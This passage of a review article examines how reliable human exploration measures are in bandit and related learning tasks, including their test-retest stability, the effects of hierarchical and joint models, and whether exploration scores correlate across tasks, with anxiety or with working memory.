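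In Zorowitz and colleagues' first experiment, 103 people saw eight robots 30 times each and returned after 3, 14 and 28 days. They got 85% right in the first session and nearly everything right from then on. Some had apparently noticed that every robot that needed a key press had a counterpart that didn't, so they could work out the answers by elimination. Because nearly everyone scored near the top, their scores varied too little to rank them well. The second experiment, with 110 people, used 24 robots that each appeared only 8 to 12 times, in groups that made elimination useless. The rank correlation between sessions was higher than in the first experiment, rising from 0.40 to 0.71 for the bias towards pressing for a reward and from 0.40 to 0.85 for the learning rate from reward.

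The table compares the parameters that most of these studies share.

| Task | People and interval | Value weight or reward sensitivity | Learning rate for rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit (Schaaf and colleagues) | 69, five weeks | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Reversal learning (Schaaf and colleagues) | 47, five weeks | 0.61 | about 0 |
| Restless bandit (London) | 47 of the 50, two weeks | about 0.5 | 0.60 |
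| Robots, first version (Zorowitz and colleagues) | 103, up to four weeks | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Robots, second version (Zorowitz and colleagues) | 110, up to two weeks | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The robot figures are not directly comparable with the others because they are rank correlations from a model that fits all of a person's sessions together, which tends to raise the result. Zorowitz and colleagues also report ICCs, which are even higher for the less stable parameters. For example, the bias towards pressing for a reward had a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and an ICC of 0.65. The correlations are the safer guide because two unrelated sessions would give an ICC of 0.5 instead of 0. This happens because the model splits each person's parameter into a common part and a deviation that is added in one session and subtracted in the other, and the ICC is the common part's share of the variance.

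Repeating a task many times doesn't guarantee stable parameters. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, people played many short runs of a learning game, and the ICC was 0.34 for reward sensitivity, 0.23 for the learning rate from wins and 0.53 for the learning rate from losses.

All these estimates are uncertain. With 69 people, an ICC of 0.42 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.6. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* (Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2025) retested 150 people on a reversal learning task after about 12 days, then simulated studies of different sizes. To estimate the share of variance due to differences between people to within 0.05, with 80% confidence, a study needed a median of 167 participants for behavioural counts and 68 for model parameters. According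 to Williams and colleagues, reliability studies usually have about 30 participants.

### What hierarchical and joint models add

The statistical method can affect a score's stability as much as the task does. Suppose a player picks the better-looking machine on all but two trials. A value weight of 3 and one of 15 may predict her choices almost equally well, so a model fitted only to her data may produce an estimate of 15 in one session and 4 in the next.

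A hierarchical model fits everyone's data at once and pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, with the strongest pull on the least certain estimates. If value weights vary between people with a variance of 4, an estimate with an error variance of 12 keeps 4 / (4 + 12), or a quarter, of its distance from the average. An estimate with an error variance of 1 keeps four-fifths. The correlation between sessions rises because the least certain estimates move the most. Pulling every estimate in by the same fraction would leave the correlation unchanged.

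In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, the hierarchical model raised the ICC of the value weight from 0.08 to 0.42. Waltmann and colleagues found a larger gain when they simulated two sessions of choices with parameters based on their participants. Sensitivity to wins had an ICC of 0.27 when they fitted each simulated player separately and 0.87 when they used a hierarchical method. Both methods used the same simulated choices, so a low ICC in a published study may partly result from fitting each participant separately.

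A joint model fits both sessions together. It estimates how strongly people's parameters correlate across sessions and uses that correlation to improve each estimate. In the London study, this raised reliability from 0.63 to 0.85 for the learning rate from losses and from about 0.5 to 0.68 for reward sensitivity. Schaaf and colleagues gained much less from the same approach. The reliability of the value weight fell from 0.47 to 0.43 in the bandit task and rose from 0.53 to 0.59 in the reversal task.

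A joint model can make a person's scores from two sessions look more alike than they are, because it uses the choices from each session to help estimate the score for the other. Waltmann and colleagues tested this with 500 simulated datasets in which they knew the true correlation between sessions. For data made up of two-way choices, simple averages and separate models substantially underestimated the correlation, while correlating each person's scores from a joint model moderately overestimated it. Reliability calculated from the variances inside the joint model, which allow for the uncertainty of each person's score, showed no obvious bias.

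A good joint model therefore gives a better estimate of how stable people's underlying tendencies are, because it removes much of the measurement error and comes closer to the stability that a very long test would find. But most studies of exploration test each person only once, so their scores are only as reliable as one session allows. A researcher who wants to know how strongly the London learning rate from losses could correlate with a questionnaire should put 0.63 into the attenuation formula, not 0.85. Waltmann and colleagues make a related point about diagnosis. A clinician who tests a single patient has neither a second session nor a group's data to use, unless someone has first collected data from a large reference sample.

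### Why studies of anxiety disagree

Psychiatric researchers want to know whether anxious people explore too little, and so never discover that the situations they avoid are safe. *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking* tested this in 416 students and other local people in Tucson, who played 80 games of the horizon task. People with more symptoms had lower scores for directed exploration. Part of this link arose because they chose the unfamiliar machine more often in the short games. Subtracting those choices lowered their exploration scores, much as it did for the impatient students in Sadeghiyeh and colleagues' study.

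The same paper reviews earlier findings, which are mixed. One study found less directed exploration in people with more somatic anxiety (bodily symptoms such as a racing heart). Another found that healthy people with more anxiety explored more, and that those with moderate anxiety performed best. Other researchers reported that people with depression explored too much. Among people with schizophrenia, those who took less pleasure in things explored less.

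Noisy scores alone could produce some of this disagreement. Suppose the true correlation between anxiety and directed exploration is −0.2. If the exploration score has a reliability of 0.3, as in Witte and colleagues' retest of the horizon task, and the anxiety questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the expected observed correlation shrinks to about −0.1. Only about one in six studies with 100 participants would then find a statistically significant negative correlation, and about one in six would find a correlation with the wrong sign. The few significant results would also exaggerate the link, because a correlation in a sample of that size has to be about −0.2 or stronger to reach significance. Even with 416 participants, a study would detect the link only about half the time.

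In this example, two studies would almost never find significant links in opposite directions, so noise is a weaker explanation for that kind of conflict. The studies also used different tasks, and "exploration" can mean quite different quantities, as it does in the horizon task and the restless bandit. The study that found more exploration in anxious people used a task in which the chances of reward or loss kept changing. Many studies also compare several exploration scores with several symptom scales, which makes it more likely that they find a link by chance.

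Some researchers compensate for low reliability with larger samples. *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility* studied reward learning in 427 people and retested 49 of them. Performance had an ICC of 0.28 on one task and 0.18 on the other. The researchers acknowledge that this may make real effects look smaller, but point out that a large sample makes such effects easier to detect. That is a fair defence of a study about averages and correlations, but a larger sample does not make an individual patient's score less noisy.

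One of a task's scores can be unreliable even when most of the others are reliable. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* retested 57 people after at least ten days. Most measures had reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77, but the reliability of the learning rate from punishment was −0.45. People who learned quickly from punishment the first time tended to learn more slowly than others the second time.

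If a score has a reliability of 0.3, patients who score one standard deviation below average will, on average, score only 0.3 standard deviations below it on a retest, even if they haven't changed. So if a clinic treated its lowest-scoring patients and tested them again, most of their deficit would disappear even if the treatment did nothing.

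## Whether behaviour in one exploration task predicts behaviour in another

A person could explore a lot in one computer game every month but be cautious in every other game. Retesting her on the same game would not reveal this, so researchers also give people several different tasks and check whether their scores correlate. The strength of the correlation between tests that are supposed to measure the same thing is called convergent validity. The simplest studies compare direct counts of behaviour, such as the number of switches, samples taken or options tried.

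### The pattern a general trait predicts

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among several measures. Suppose people differ in a general tendency to explore, and this tendency is the only thing the tasks have in common. Each measure then correlates with the tendency to some degree, which is its loading, and the expected correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings:

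correlation between two measures = loading of one × loading of the other

If a general tendency to explore influences behaviour in every task, three tasks with loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on that tendency should correlate with one another at 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. If the tasks are poor measures of the tendency, the correlations will be weaker but should all still be positive. If people instead have separate habits for each task, measures will agree only when they come from the same task.

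Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations and tests how well one or more factors can reproduce those correlations. It can't identify what a factor measures. For example, people who rush through an online study will open few boxes and take few samples in every task. With many such participants, a study would produce a common factor that measures carelessness.

### Small studies with conflicting answers

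*Foraging, exploration, or search* (von Helversen, Mata and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people have a general tendency to explore. In the study, 261 people completed two versions of each of three tasks: searching for fish in a series of ponds, a bandit task, and choosing a candidate from a pool of applicants. Individual differences were stable across the two versions of a task, but the paper reports no single factor behind exploration in all three tasks.

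Some of the links were the opposite of what a general drive to explore would predict. Anvari and colleagues found that people who visited more ponds switched less often in the bandit task, but this link was significant only after outliers were removed. The foraging task may be a poor test, though. A pond yields less as the player fishes it, so players may leave because the catch is shrinking rather than because they are curious about the next pond.

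*Individual differences in exploring versus exploiting and links to delay discounting*, by Meyers and Koehler, also found mixed signs in four online studies and a pilot. They began with two tasks. In the secretary problem, the player interviews job applicants one at a time, learns only how each ranks among those seen so far, and can't return to anyone she has rejected. Her exploration score is the number of applicants she rejects. In the observe-or-bet task, a machine lights up red or blue on every turn. The player can either watch which colour comes on, which earns nothing, or bet on a colour without seeing the result. Her exploration score is the number of turns she spends watching.

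The two scores correlated at −0.08 among about 190 people. More than a fifth of them hired the first applicant, so Meyers and Koehler suspected that many had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. In the next study they kept only people who passed comprehension questions, and the correlation was 0.15 among about 150 people, which was still not statistically significant.

They then added two tasks. In the sampling paradigm, the player can try two lotteries for free as often as she likes before choosing one to play for real. In a card search, she either turns over a new card or collects the points on one she has already found. Each participant did two of the four tasks, so each correlation came from only 52 to 71 people. Five of the six correlations were negative, ranging from −0.02 to −0.33. The sixth, between rejecting applicants and sampling lotteries, was 0.29. It was similar, at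 0.24, in a later study of about 160 people with four rounds of each task.

Meyers and Koehler suggest that people adapt to whatever each task rewards, and that this hides any general tendency to explore. They also noticed that their counts of exploration in the two tasks were not quite comparable. All rejections of applicants come before the hire, but a player in the observe-or-bet task can bet for a while and then go back to watching, perhaps out of boredom. When they counted only the turns spent watching before the first bet, the correlation with rejections was 0.20 in the pilot, 0.19 in the first study and 0.04 in the second.

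The highest correlations come from *Individual differences in exploration and persistence* (Dale, Sampers and colleagues, 2018), which tested 30 students and then another 95. In the chain task, one key gives a guaranteed point. The other usually moves the player along a chain of boxes that gives no points until the end, which gives 100. In the grid task, the player uncovers boxes one by one and can stop at any time to settle for the best one found, which then earns its points again for every remaining click. Anvari and colleagues give the correlations between the two tasks as 0.48 and 0.64. Neither task was related to how long the students persisted with puzzles, some of them unsolvable, so general diligence is unlikely to explain the correlations.

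The most awkward conflict is between two studies that compared people's behaviour in the sampling paradigm and the observe-or-bet task. Meyers and Koehler found a correlation of −0.33 in 56 people, while Anvari and colleagues found one of 0.44 in a pilot with 38 people. Both results were statistically significant, and either alone could have supported a confident conclusion.

Anvari and colleagues attribute the opposite correlations to the small samples, in which chance can produce a significant correlation of either sign. This is probably part of the explanation, but the 95% intervals (−0.55 to −0.07 and 0.14 to 0.67) don't overlap, and two samples with the same true correlation would differ this much only about once in 5,000 tries. The contrast is less surprising given that the researchers noticed this pair among many others. The task versions also differed. Meyers and Koehler's observe-or-bet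 task had rounds of 20 and 30 turns, while the pilot's had rounds of 50.

The negative correlation of −0.33 is also doubtful because one of the two measures was unreliable. In that study, the number of turns spent watching in the observe-or-bet task correlated at only 0.20 between the two rounds, which gives the average of both rounds a reliability of about 0.33. The sampling task had a reliability of about 0.88. With these reliabilities, the underlying tendencies would have to correlate at about −0.61 to produce the observed correlation, which is hard to believe of two such similar tasks.

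### Seven measures from the same 678 people

Anvari and colleagues ran a large study to test whether people's behaviour in one common exploration task predicts their behaviour in another. The 678 participants did five tasks, with bonuses that depended on their points, and filled in four self-report scales. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected the main data, so they couldn't choose their main tests after seeing the results.

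In the bandit task, participants clicked one of five buttons 40 times per block and collected the payoff from each click. In the alien game, they switched ten features of an artwork on or off and sold each combination to aliens whose tastes they didn't know. In the optional stopping task, they paid a small fee for each box they opened, up to 20, and received the value of the best one. In the sampling paradigm, they could try two buttons up to 100 times for free before choosing one for payment. In the observe-or-bet task, they had 50 turns in each block.

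Two of the tasks each provided two measures. The table reports internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha, calculated across the blocks of a session. The last column gives the correlation between sessions for the 254 people who returned after a month.

| Task | What the measure counts | Internal consistency | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Switches between buttons | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Bandit | Clicks on a button other than the best so far | 0.86 | 0.49 |
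| Alien game | Features changed from the best artwork so far | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Alien game | New combinations tried | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Optional stopping | Boxes opened | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Sampling paradigm | Samples taken | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Observe or bet | Turns spent watching | 0.72 | 0.54 |

People were fairly consistent within each task. Their answers on the self-report scales were somewhat more consistent, with retest correlations from 0.59 to 0.77. Simulated players who never changed their strategy had retest correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 on the two bandit measures, so the real players' lower correlations seem to reflect changes in how they played. In optional stopping, the simulated players' retest correlation was only 0.63. Luck matters more in that task, because a player who finds a valuable box early has little reason to open another.

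For each pair of measures, Anvari and colleagues tested whether the correlation was clearly above zero and, if not, whether it was clearly below 0.2, their minimum for convergent validity. Because they tested 55 pairs, they required a p-value below 0.0009. For a pair with data from all 678 people, a correlation above about 0.12 counted as clearly above zero, one below about 0.08 counted as clearly below 0.2, and anything in between was inconclusive.

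Of the nineteen pairs of behavioural measures that compared one task with another, two showed a significant positive correlation, thirteen had correlations clearly below 0.2, and four were inconclusive. Both positive results involved the number of features changed in the alien game, which correlated with the two bandit measures at 0.17 and 0.23. A correlation of 0.23 means that 57 of every 100 people in the upper half on one measure are also in the upper half on the other.

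The self-report scales did not predict behaviour any better. None of the 28 correlations between a scale and a behavioural measure was significantly positive, and 26 were clearly below 0.2. The scales mostly agreed with one another. This could mean that they measure a real tendency, but the same agreement would appear if some people tended to give high ratings whatever the question.

### Models with and without a general factor

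Anvari and colleagues then split the sample at random, developed factor models on one half and tested them on the other. The closer the fit index in the table is to 1, the better the model reproduces the observed correlations.

| Model | Fit in the second half |
|---|---|
| One exploration factor behind all 11 measures | 0.47 |
| One factor for behaviour and one for self-reports | 0.81 |
| A general factor plus one for behaviour and one for self-reports | 0.94 |
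| Separate factors for the bandit task, the alien game and self-reports, with the other three tasks on their own | 0.99 |

The single-factor model failed badly. No behavioural measure had a loading above 0.16, so the factor mostly reflected how people answered questionnaires.

Adding a general factor to the model with separate behaviour and self-report factors gave a reasonable fit, but the general factor made little sense as a tendency to explore. In the first half of the sample, five of the 11 measures had negative loadings on it, which would mean that people with a stronger general tendency to explore explored less on those measures. In the second half, only the two bandit measures and one alien-game measure had loadings above 0.3.

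Anvari and colleagues therefore preferred the last model, in which the behavioural factors belong to particular tasks. This model also fitted better than the one with a general factor when they repeated the random split 1,000 times. However, in the second half, it gave the number of new combinations tried in the alien game a loading of 1.14. They interpret loadings as correlations, which can't exceed 1. Estimates of this kind can become unstable when a factor has only two measures.

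Their preferred model also allows some overlap between tasks. The bandit and alien-game factors correlated at 0.32 in the first half of the sample. In both tasks, players choose repeatedly among options and earn rewards as they go, and people seem to approach the two somewhat similarly. The data rule out one strong tendency behind all five tasks, but they don't show that behaviour in each task is unrelated to behaviour in the others.

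### How much overlap measurement error could hide

Low correlations could come from unreliable scores, as the attenuation formula shows. Anvari and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the behavioural measures were about as internally consistent as the questionnaires. But internal consistency within a single session doesn't show that scores are stable over time, as they should be if they measure a trait.

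Anvari and colleagues' test puts the observed correlation between the sampling and observe-or-bet tasks below 0.2. Correcting that limit for measurement error gives very different results depending on which reliability is used. With retest reliabilities, the correlation between tendencies that last from month to month could be at most 0.2 / √(0.47 × 0.54), or about 0.40. With internal consistency, the correlation between whatever tendencies people had on the day could be at most 0.2 / √(0.90 × 0.72), or about 0.25.

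The published test doesn't rule out a moderate correlation, as high as 0.40, between stable tendencies to explore, and a correlation that size would matter. That upper limit is too high, though, if people explore more in every task on some days than on others.

Both figures are upper limits, and the actual result was well below them. The test's p-value of 0.0001 implies an observed correlation of about 0.06 in size. The retest correction raises this to 0.12, and the other correction raises it to 0.07. If the two tasks had measured the same stable tendency, their scores should have correlated at about 0.50.

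Correcting for measurement error matters more for the pairs that already showed some agreement. When corrected using retest reliability, the correlation between the alien game and the bandit task rises from 0.23 to about 0.41. The correlation between optional stopping and sampling, for which the evidence was inconclusive, rises from about 0.11 to about 0.25. Measurement error is therefore probably hiding some modest overlap, but the corrected correlations are still too low to indicate a strong general trait.

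### Other explanations for the weak correlations

Anvari and colleagues say that their results fit the simplest interpretation, that people have no general tendency to explore, but that it is too soon to accept it. On this view, someone may try every new restaurant but keep the same friends for life.

Another possibility is that the tasks are too different. Anvari and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing tasks that pose the same basic dilemma and leaving out foraging and the secretary problem. They point out that the sampling and observe-or-bet tasks are very alike, since in both a player gathers information without earning anything until she decides to act on it. They accept that behaviour might correlate well across tasks that are even more alike, as it did in Dale and colleagues' study, but say that a general tendency would also have to appear across tasks that differ. It isn't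 obvious that the chain and grid tasks are more alike than the sampling and observe-or-bet tasks, so Dale and colleagues' small samples may also have contributed to the difference in results.

People give up different things to explore in each task. Sampling takes only time, watching the light uses up a turn that could have earned a point, and opening a box requires a fee. A patient person might take many samples while someone who hates small fees opens few boxes, even if both are equally interested in learning. A simple count of exploratory choices can't separate these motives. Witte and colleagues used fitted models instead and found two latent factors across three bandit tasks.

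Laboratory tasks may also be too artificial. Real exploration can involve fear, pleasure and long-standing habits, which might make a person explore consistently when choosing foods, journeys and friends even if she doesn't in laboratory tasks. Anvari and colleagues can't test this because they didn't observe anyone's daily life. They cite Alessandretti and colleagues, who used records of people's movements and phone contacts and found that those who described themselves as more extraverted explored more in everyday life. This suggests that questionnaires may measure something the tasks don't.

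Consistent exploration in daily life would still be hard to interpret, because opportunity alone could make someone look like an explorer in several areas. Anvari and colleagues note that people who travel a lot also encounter more strangers and more unfamiliar food, and that a large city offers more to explore than a small town.

An older experiment suggests that searching in one task can affect how people search in a very different one. Association for Psychological Science's *The Grass is Always Greener…Or is It* describes volunteers who searched for resources in a spatial game and then for words they could make from a set of letters. Those whose resources had been spread out, which made it better to keep moving, were also readier to swap their letters for new ones. The layout of the first game seems to have caused this, rather than a lasting difference between people. People may therefore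 share a search mechanism that works across tasks, even if individuals' scores on those tasks don't correlate.

### Risk preference and cognitive ability

Researchers who study risk-taking face a similar puzzle. In 2017, Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk preference, including gambling tasks, questions about willingness to take risks, and reports of how often people did risky things. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that the average correlations they found ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind and from 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds. Yet Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, this factor accounted for 61% of the variance the model explained and had a six-month retest reliability of 0.85.

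A stable factor can emerge from such weak correlations because there were so many measures. If 39 measures correlate at an average of 0.1, their sum has a reliability of about 0.81, since the errors largely cancel out. The sum of five such measures has a reliability of only 0.36, so a battery of five exploration tasks could miss a weak general factor that a much larger battery would detect. The average correlation for exploration may be below 0.1, though, because thirteen of the nineteen correlations between tasks were below about 0.08.

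Risk research also shows a gap between what people say and what they do in tasks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 risk measures from more than 579,000 respondents. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, and found little agreement across measures. Low reliability is a better explanation for weak agreement in the risk tasks than in the exploration tasks, where the lowest retest correlation was 0.44.

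People's scores on different tests of cognitive ability can agree well. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 255 students 24 tests twice, two weeks apart. Leaving out measurement error, they attributed about 69% of the variance in scores to lasting abilities, 26% to the particular task and 4% to the session.

The figure of 69% overstates the contrast with exploration because it covers eight separate abilities, some of them measured with nearly identical tests. For example, three similar list-learning tests measured long-term memory. It is fairer to compare tests that are very different. Completing visual patterns correlated at 0.40 with recalling words from a list, or about 0.58 after correction for retest reliability. The same correction gives 0.41 for the alien game and the bandit task, the best-matched pair of exploration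 tasks, and only 0.12 for sampling and observing.

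## Whether fitted model parameters carry over between tasks

How often a player picks the worse-looking option depends on the game as well as the player. A person with a value weight of 0.2 and no uncertainty bonus picks the worse-looking of two machines 31% of the time when they look 4 points apart, but 2% of the time when they look 20 points apart. A researcher who only counted these choices would call her adventurous in the first game and cautious in the second. A fitted model accounts for the size of the gap, so it should estimate a value weight of 0.2 in both games.

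Many researchers hope that fitting a model will generally separate the effects of a task from parameter values that describe the person. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, argue that much research relies on this hope without testing it. For example, researchers who compare learning rates from two studies in a review assume that a high learning rate is a personal trait that any suitable task would reveal. If this assumption is right, the weak correlations that Anvari and colleagues found may be partly due to their use of counts, and fitted parameters should agree more closely across tasks.

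### Three bandits, played twice

Witte and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether fitted exploration parameters carry over between tasks. They recruited 357 people online, kept 236 after checks on attention and performance, and had 175 left after a second session six weeks later. In each session, participants played the horizon task, the two-armed bandit and the restless bandit. They also did three tests of working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and filled in five questionnaires. Everyone in a session had the same possible payouts, so differences between players could not come from some having better-paying machines.

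The table gives the retest reliability of each score over the six weeks. For the horizon task, the scores in the first two rows are differences between long and short games.

| | Horizon task | Two-armed bandit | Restless bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed exploration | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Value weight | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Switch rate | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed bandit and the restless bandit, but the two correlations involving the horizon task were only 0.12 and 0.17. Value weights were less consistent, with very low correlations across tasks and a negative one (−0.17) between the two-armed and restless bandits. Taken literally, the negative correlation would mean that people who followed expected reward more closely in one of these games tended to follow it less closely in the other.

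A more likely explanation is a fault in the model of the two-armed bandit. The model includes the value difference twice, once alone and once divided by total uncertainty, and these two predictors had average correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. When predictors are so alike, a high weight on the first and a low weight on the second fit a person's choices about as well as the reverse. Across participants, the two estimated weights correlated at −0.88, so the value weight depended heavily on how the fitting procedure happened to split the effect between the two predictors.

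The simple switch rate was more consistent across tasks than the fitted parameters. Its correlations across the three tasks ranged from 0.36 to 0.49, about as high as those among the three working-memory tests. If models isolated the personal part of behaviour, the fitted parameters should have been more consistent than the switch rate. Exploration may not be what the switch rates have in common, though, since lasting differences in boredom or forgetfulness would also make them correlate. The tasks were also more alike than those in Anvari and colleagues' study, since all three were bandits.

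### What the correlations might be without noise

None of these scores is very reliable, so the attenuation formula should raise the correlations. For directed exploration in the two-armed and restless bandits, it gives 0.39 / √(0.51 × 0.51) = 0.76. The two correlations with the horizon task rise from 0.12 and 0.17 to 0.31 and 0.43. A correlation of 0.76 would be strong. About 77 of every 100 people in the upper half on one task would also be in the upper half on the other.

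These corrected figures are much less certain than they look. In a sample of 175, an observed correlation of 0.39 is compatible with a true one from about 0.26 to 0.51. Dividing both ends by 0.51, as in the correction above, gives a corrected range of 0.50 to 0.99. For the weakest pair, the corrected range is about −0.07 to 0.67. The reliabilities are also estimates. The horizon task's reliability of 0.30 could be as low as about 0.16 or as high as about 0.43. That uncertainty alone would put the weakest pair's corrected correlation anywhere from 0.42, at the lowest reliability, to 0.26, at the highest.

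The timing of the measurements also differs. Participants did all three tasks in one sitting, but each reliability comes from two measurements taken six weeks apart. The formula therefore divides a correlation that includes the effects of participants' condition that day by a figure that excludes them, and the result can even exceed 1. As an estimate of the correlation between lasting tendencies, 0.76 is more likely to be too high than too low.

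The formula also assumes that all error is random, but the two bandit tasks may share some systematic error. Witte and colleagues fitted both with a Kalman filter, which would misdescribe a forgetful player in a similar way in both tasks, and this shared error would be counted as agreement between the player's scores. The horizon task's model averages the four payouts a player has seen, so it would not share this error, which may be one reason the task agreed less with the other two.

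### A simpler model and two factors

Witte and colleagues then changed the measurement in three ways. They removed the second value term from the model of the two-armed bandit. In the horizon task, they used only the long games, so that its parameters measured levels, as in the other two tasks, instead of differences between long and short games. They also estimated latent factors behind the three tasks, using a method that allows the errors of two parameters from the same task to be correlated.

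The reliability of the value weight rose from 0.11 to 0.61 in the horizon task but fell slightly, to 0.41, in the two-armed bandit. All three tasks now loaded similarly on a single factor.

| Loading on its factor | Horizon task | Two-armed bandit | Restless bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value weight | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Directed exploration | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Multiplying the loadings in the first row in pairs gives correlations of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.42 between the tasks' value weights. The value-weight factor from the first session correlated at 0.78 with the same factor six weeks later, so people seem to have lasting differences in how closely they follow expected reward, at least in bandit tasks. The 0.78 applies to what the tasks have in common after the model has removed noise and task-specific variation. A plain average of a person's three value weights would be less stable, because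 the loadings imply that only about 64% of its variance comes from the common factor.

Directed exploration did not benefit, and its reliability in the horizon task fell from 0.30 to 0.18. Witte and colleagues' supplementary information shows that the earlier stability came mainly from short games, where people could not use what they learned from the unfamiliar machine. In those games, people's weight on unfamiliarity correlated at 0.51 across the two sessions. In long games, where they could use what they learned, the correlation was only 0.17, or 0.01 when each participant was fitted separately. The correlation may be lower in long games because people differed less from one another there. Still, the part that lasted looks more like a liking or dislike of unknown odds than like exploration.

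The directed factor is nearly the same as the restless bandit's score. Based on its squared loadings, it accounts for 79% of the variance in that task, 20% in the two-armed bandit and 2% in the horizon task. Only about half of the variance in the restless bandit's score lasted six weeks, so either the 79% includes much that was specific to the day of testing rather than a trait, or the loading is too high. The loadings also don't test whether a common factor exists, because a one-factor model with three measures has just enough free parameters to reproduce the three correlations exactly.

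The next comparison could have failed, and it favoured two separate factors. A model with one factor behind all six parameters had a fit index of 0.87, compared with about 0.99 for a model that kept the value weight and directed exploration apart. This result comes only from the second session. In the first, the two-factor model produced a negative variance, which is impossible, so it is unknown whether the directed factor is stable over time. Witte and colleagues suggest that people may need practice before they settle on a way of exploring.

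The two factors also correlated at 0.64. Surprisingly, this means that people who explored least at random tended to have the highest uncertainty bonuses. Jach and colleagues, who used nine tasks, had found low random exploration and high uncertainty bonuses at opposite ends of a single factor. Witte and colleagues think the studies' different models may explain the conflicting results. It's also possible that attentive players choose less erratically and keep better track of what they don't know, which would raise both parameters together.

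### Players who avoided the unknown

Witte and colleagues' participants mostly did not seek out what they knew little about, although the term "directed exploration" suggests that people do. In the restless bandit, the average uncertainty bonus was negative in both sessions (−0.41 and −0.47), meaning that the typical player passed over unfamiliar machines more often than the machines' estimated payouts could explain. In the two-armed bandit, the average was positive at first but turned negative after about five choices. In the long games of the horizon task, it was barely above zero in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second.

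Participants still showed the usual horizon effect, but they did so because they avoided the unfamiliar machine in short games and mostly stopped avoiding it in long ones. So in these data, people who score high on directed exploration often avoid the unknown less than others do, and may never seek it.

To test whether exploring would have increased earnings, Witte and colleagues simulated players with many combinations of value weight and uncertainty bonus. A higher value weight increased earnings in every task, up to a point. A higher uncertainty bonus increased earnings strongly in the restless bandit, slightly in the two-armed bandit and not at all in the horizon task.

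They simulated the horizon task and found that trying the less familiar machine at the first free choice of a long game never changed the player's estimate of which machine was better, because the four forced choices had already determined it. With the payouts from Zajkowski and colleagues' experiment, which were probably noisier, the extra sample changed the estimate in 12.5% of games and improved it in about 9%.

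A participant who noticed this had no reason to explore in Witte and colleagues' horizon task and a good reason to explore in their restless bandit. Someone who responded sensibly to both would look inconsistent, which may have lowered the correlations of 0.12 and 0.17. Earnings can't fully explain the low correlations, because the average participant avoided uncertainty in the restless bandit, where seeking it would have earned the most. But little money was at stake. Witte and colleagues note that the best strategy usually earns only a few cents more than a simple rule of thumb.

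Their horizon task also differed from the original in using only 80 games and in not leaving the earlier payouts on the screen, so players had to remember them. In the two-armed bandit, they did not tell players which machines were steady and which drifted. Most of these changes made the three tasks more comparable, but the low figures for the horizon task may not apply to the original version. Fewer games make each person's score noisier, and hiding the payouts makes the task partly a memory test.

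### Exploring less or remembering more

Because a forgetful player gets a low value weight, some of what looks like random exploration may be poor memory. The latent factor for working memory correlated at 0.37 with the value-weight factor and at 0.16 with the directed factor. These correlations correspond to 14% and 3% of the variance, so Witte and colleagues overstate the relationship when they describe the exploration factors as highly correlated with working memory. Most of the value-weight factor's stability must come from something else, which may not be exploration either. Motivation, attention to a dull online game and a clear grasp of the rules would also make a person's choices follow value more closely, and the three memory tests don't measure them.

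Other evidence supports a real effect of memory. Witte and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants' choices in the horizon task were less guided by value when they had to do a second, memory-taxing task at the same time. Witte and colleagues may also have weakened the link in their own data by excluding people who played no better than chance, some of whom probably had trouble remembering the payouts.

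Memory may also account for some of the links between exploration and mental health. The factor for anxiety and depression correlated at −0.24 with working memory but had no significant correlation with either exploration factor. A study that measured exploration and symptoms, but not memory, could find a link between the two that came from memory alone.

### Like-named parameters in five tasks

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, tested whether fitted parameters carry over between tasks, using a larger sample and a wider range of tasks. They gave 548 people in the UK five tasks online, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later.

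Two of the tasks were bandits. One had four doors whose chances of a win and of a loss drifted over 200 choices, and the other was a version of Gershman's two-armed bandit. In the remaining three, participants decided whether a reward was worth the mental effort of sorting digits quickly, chose between sure amounts and 50–50 gambles, or judged which way a cloud of dots was moving when one answer was rewarded more often than the other. Pike and colleagues compared five models for each task and kept the best, so a single badly chosen model cannot explain the results.

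The parameters passed the usual checks. Nearly all could be recovered well from simulated choices, and their average retest reliability was 0.43 when the two sessions were fitted separately and 0.64 when they were fitted jointly. The exception was the dot task, where three of the four parameters had a reliability of about zero.

Pike and colleagues preregistered the prediction that parameters with the same role would correlate across tasks, but most did not. Only parameters resembling the value weight did, and the strongest correlation, between the two bandit tasks, was just 0.23 in absolute value. When they fitted both bandit tasks in one model, which allows for uncertainty in each person's parameters, the correlation rose to 0.35, with a plausible range from 0.26 to 0.43.

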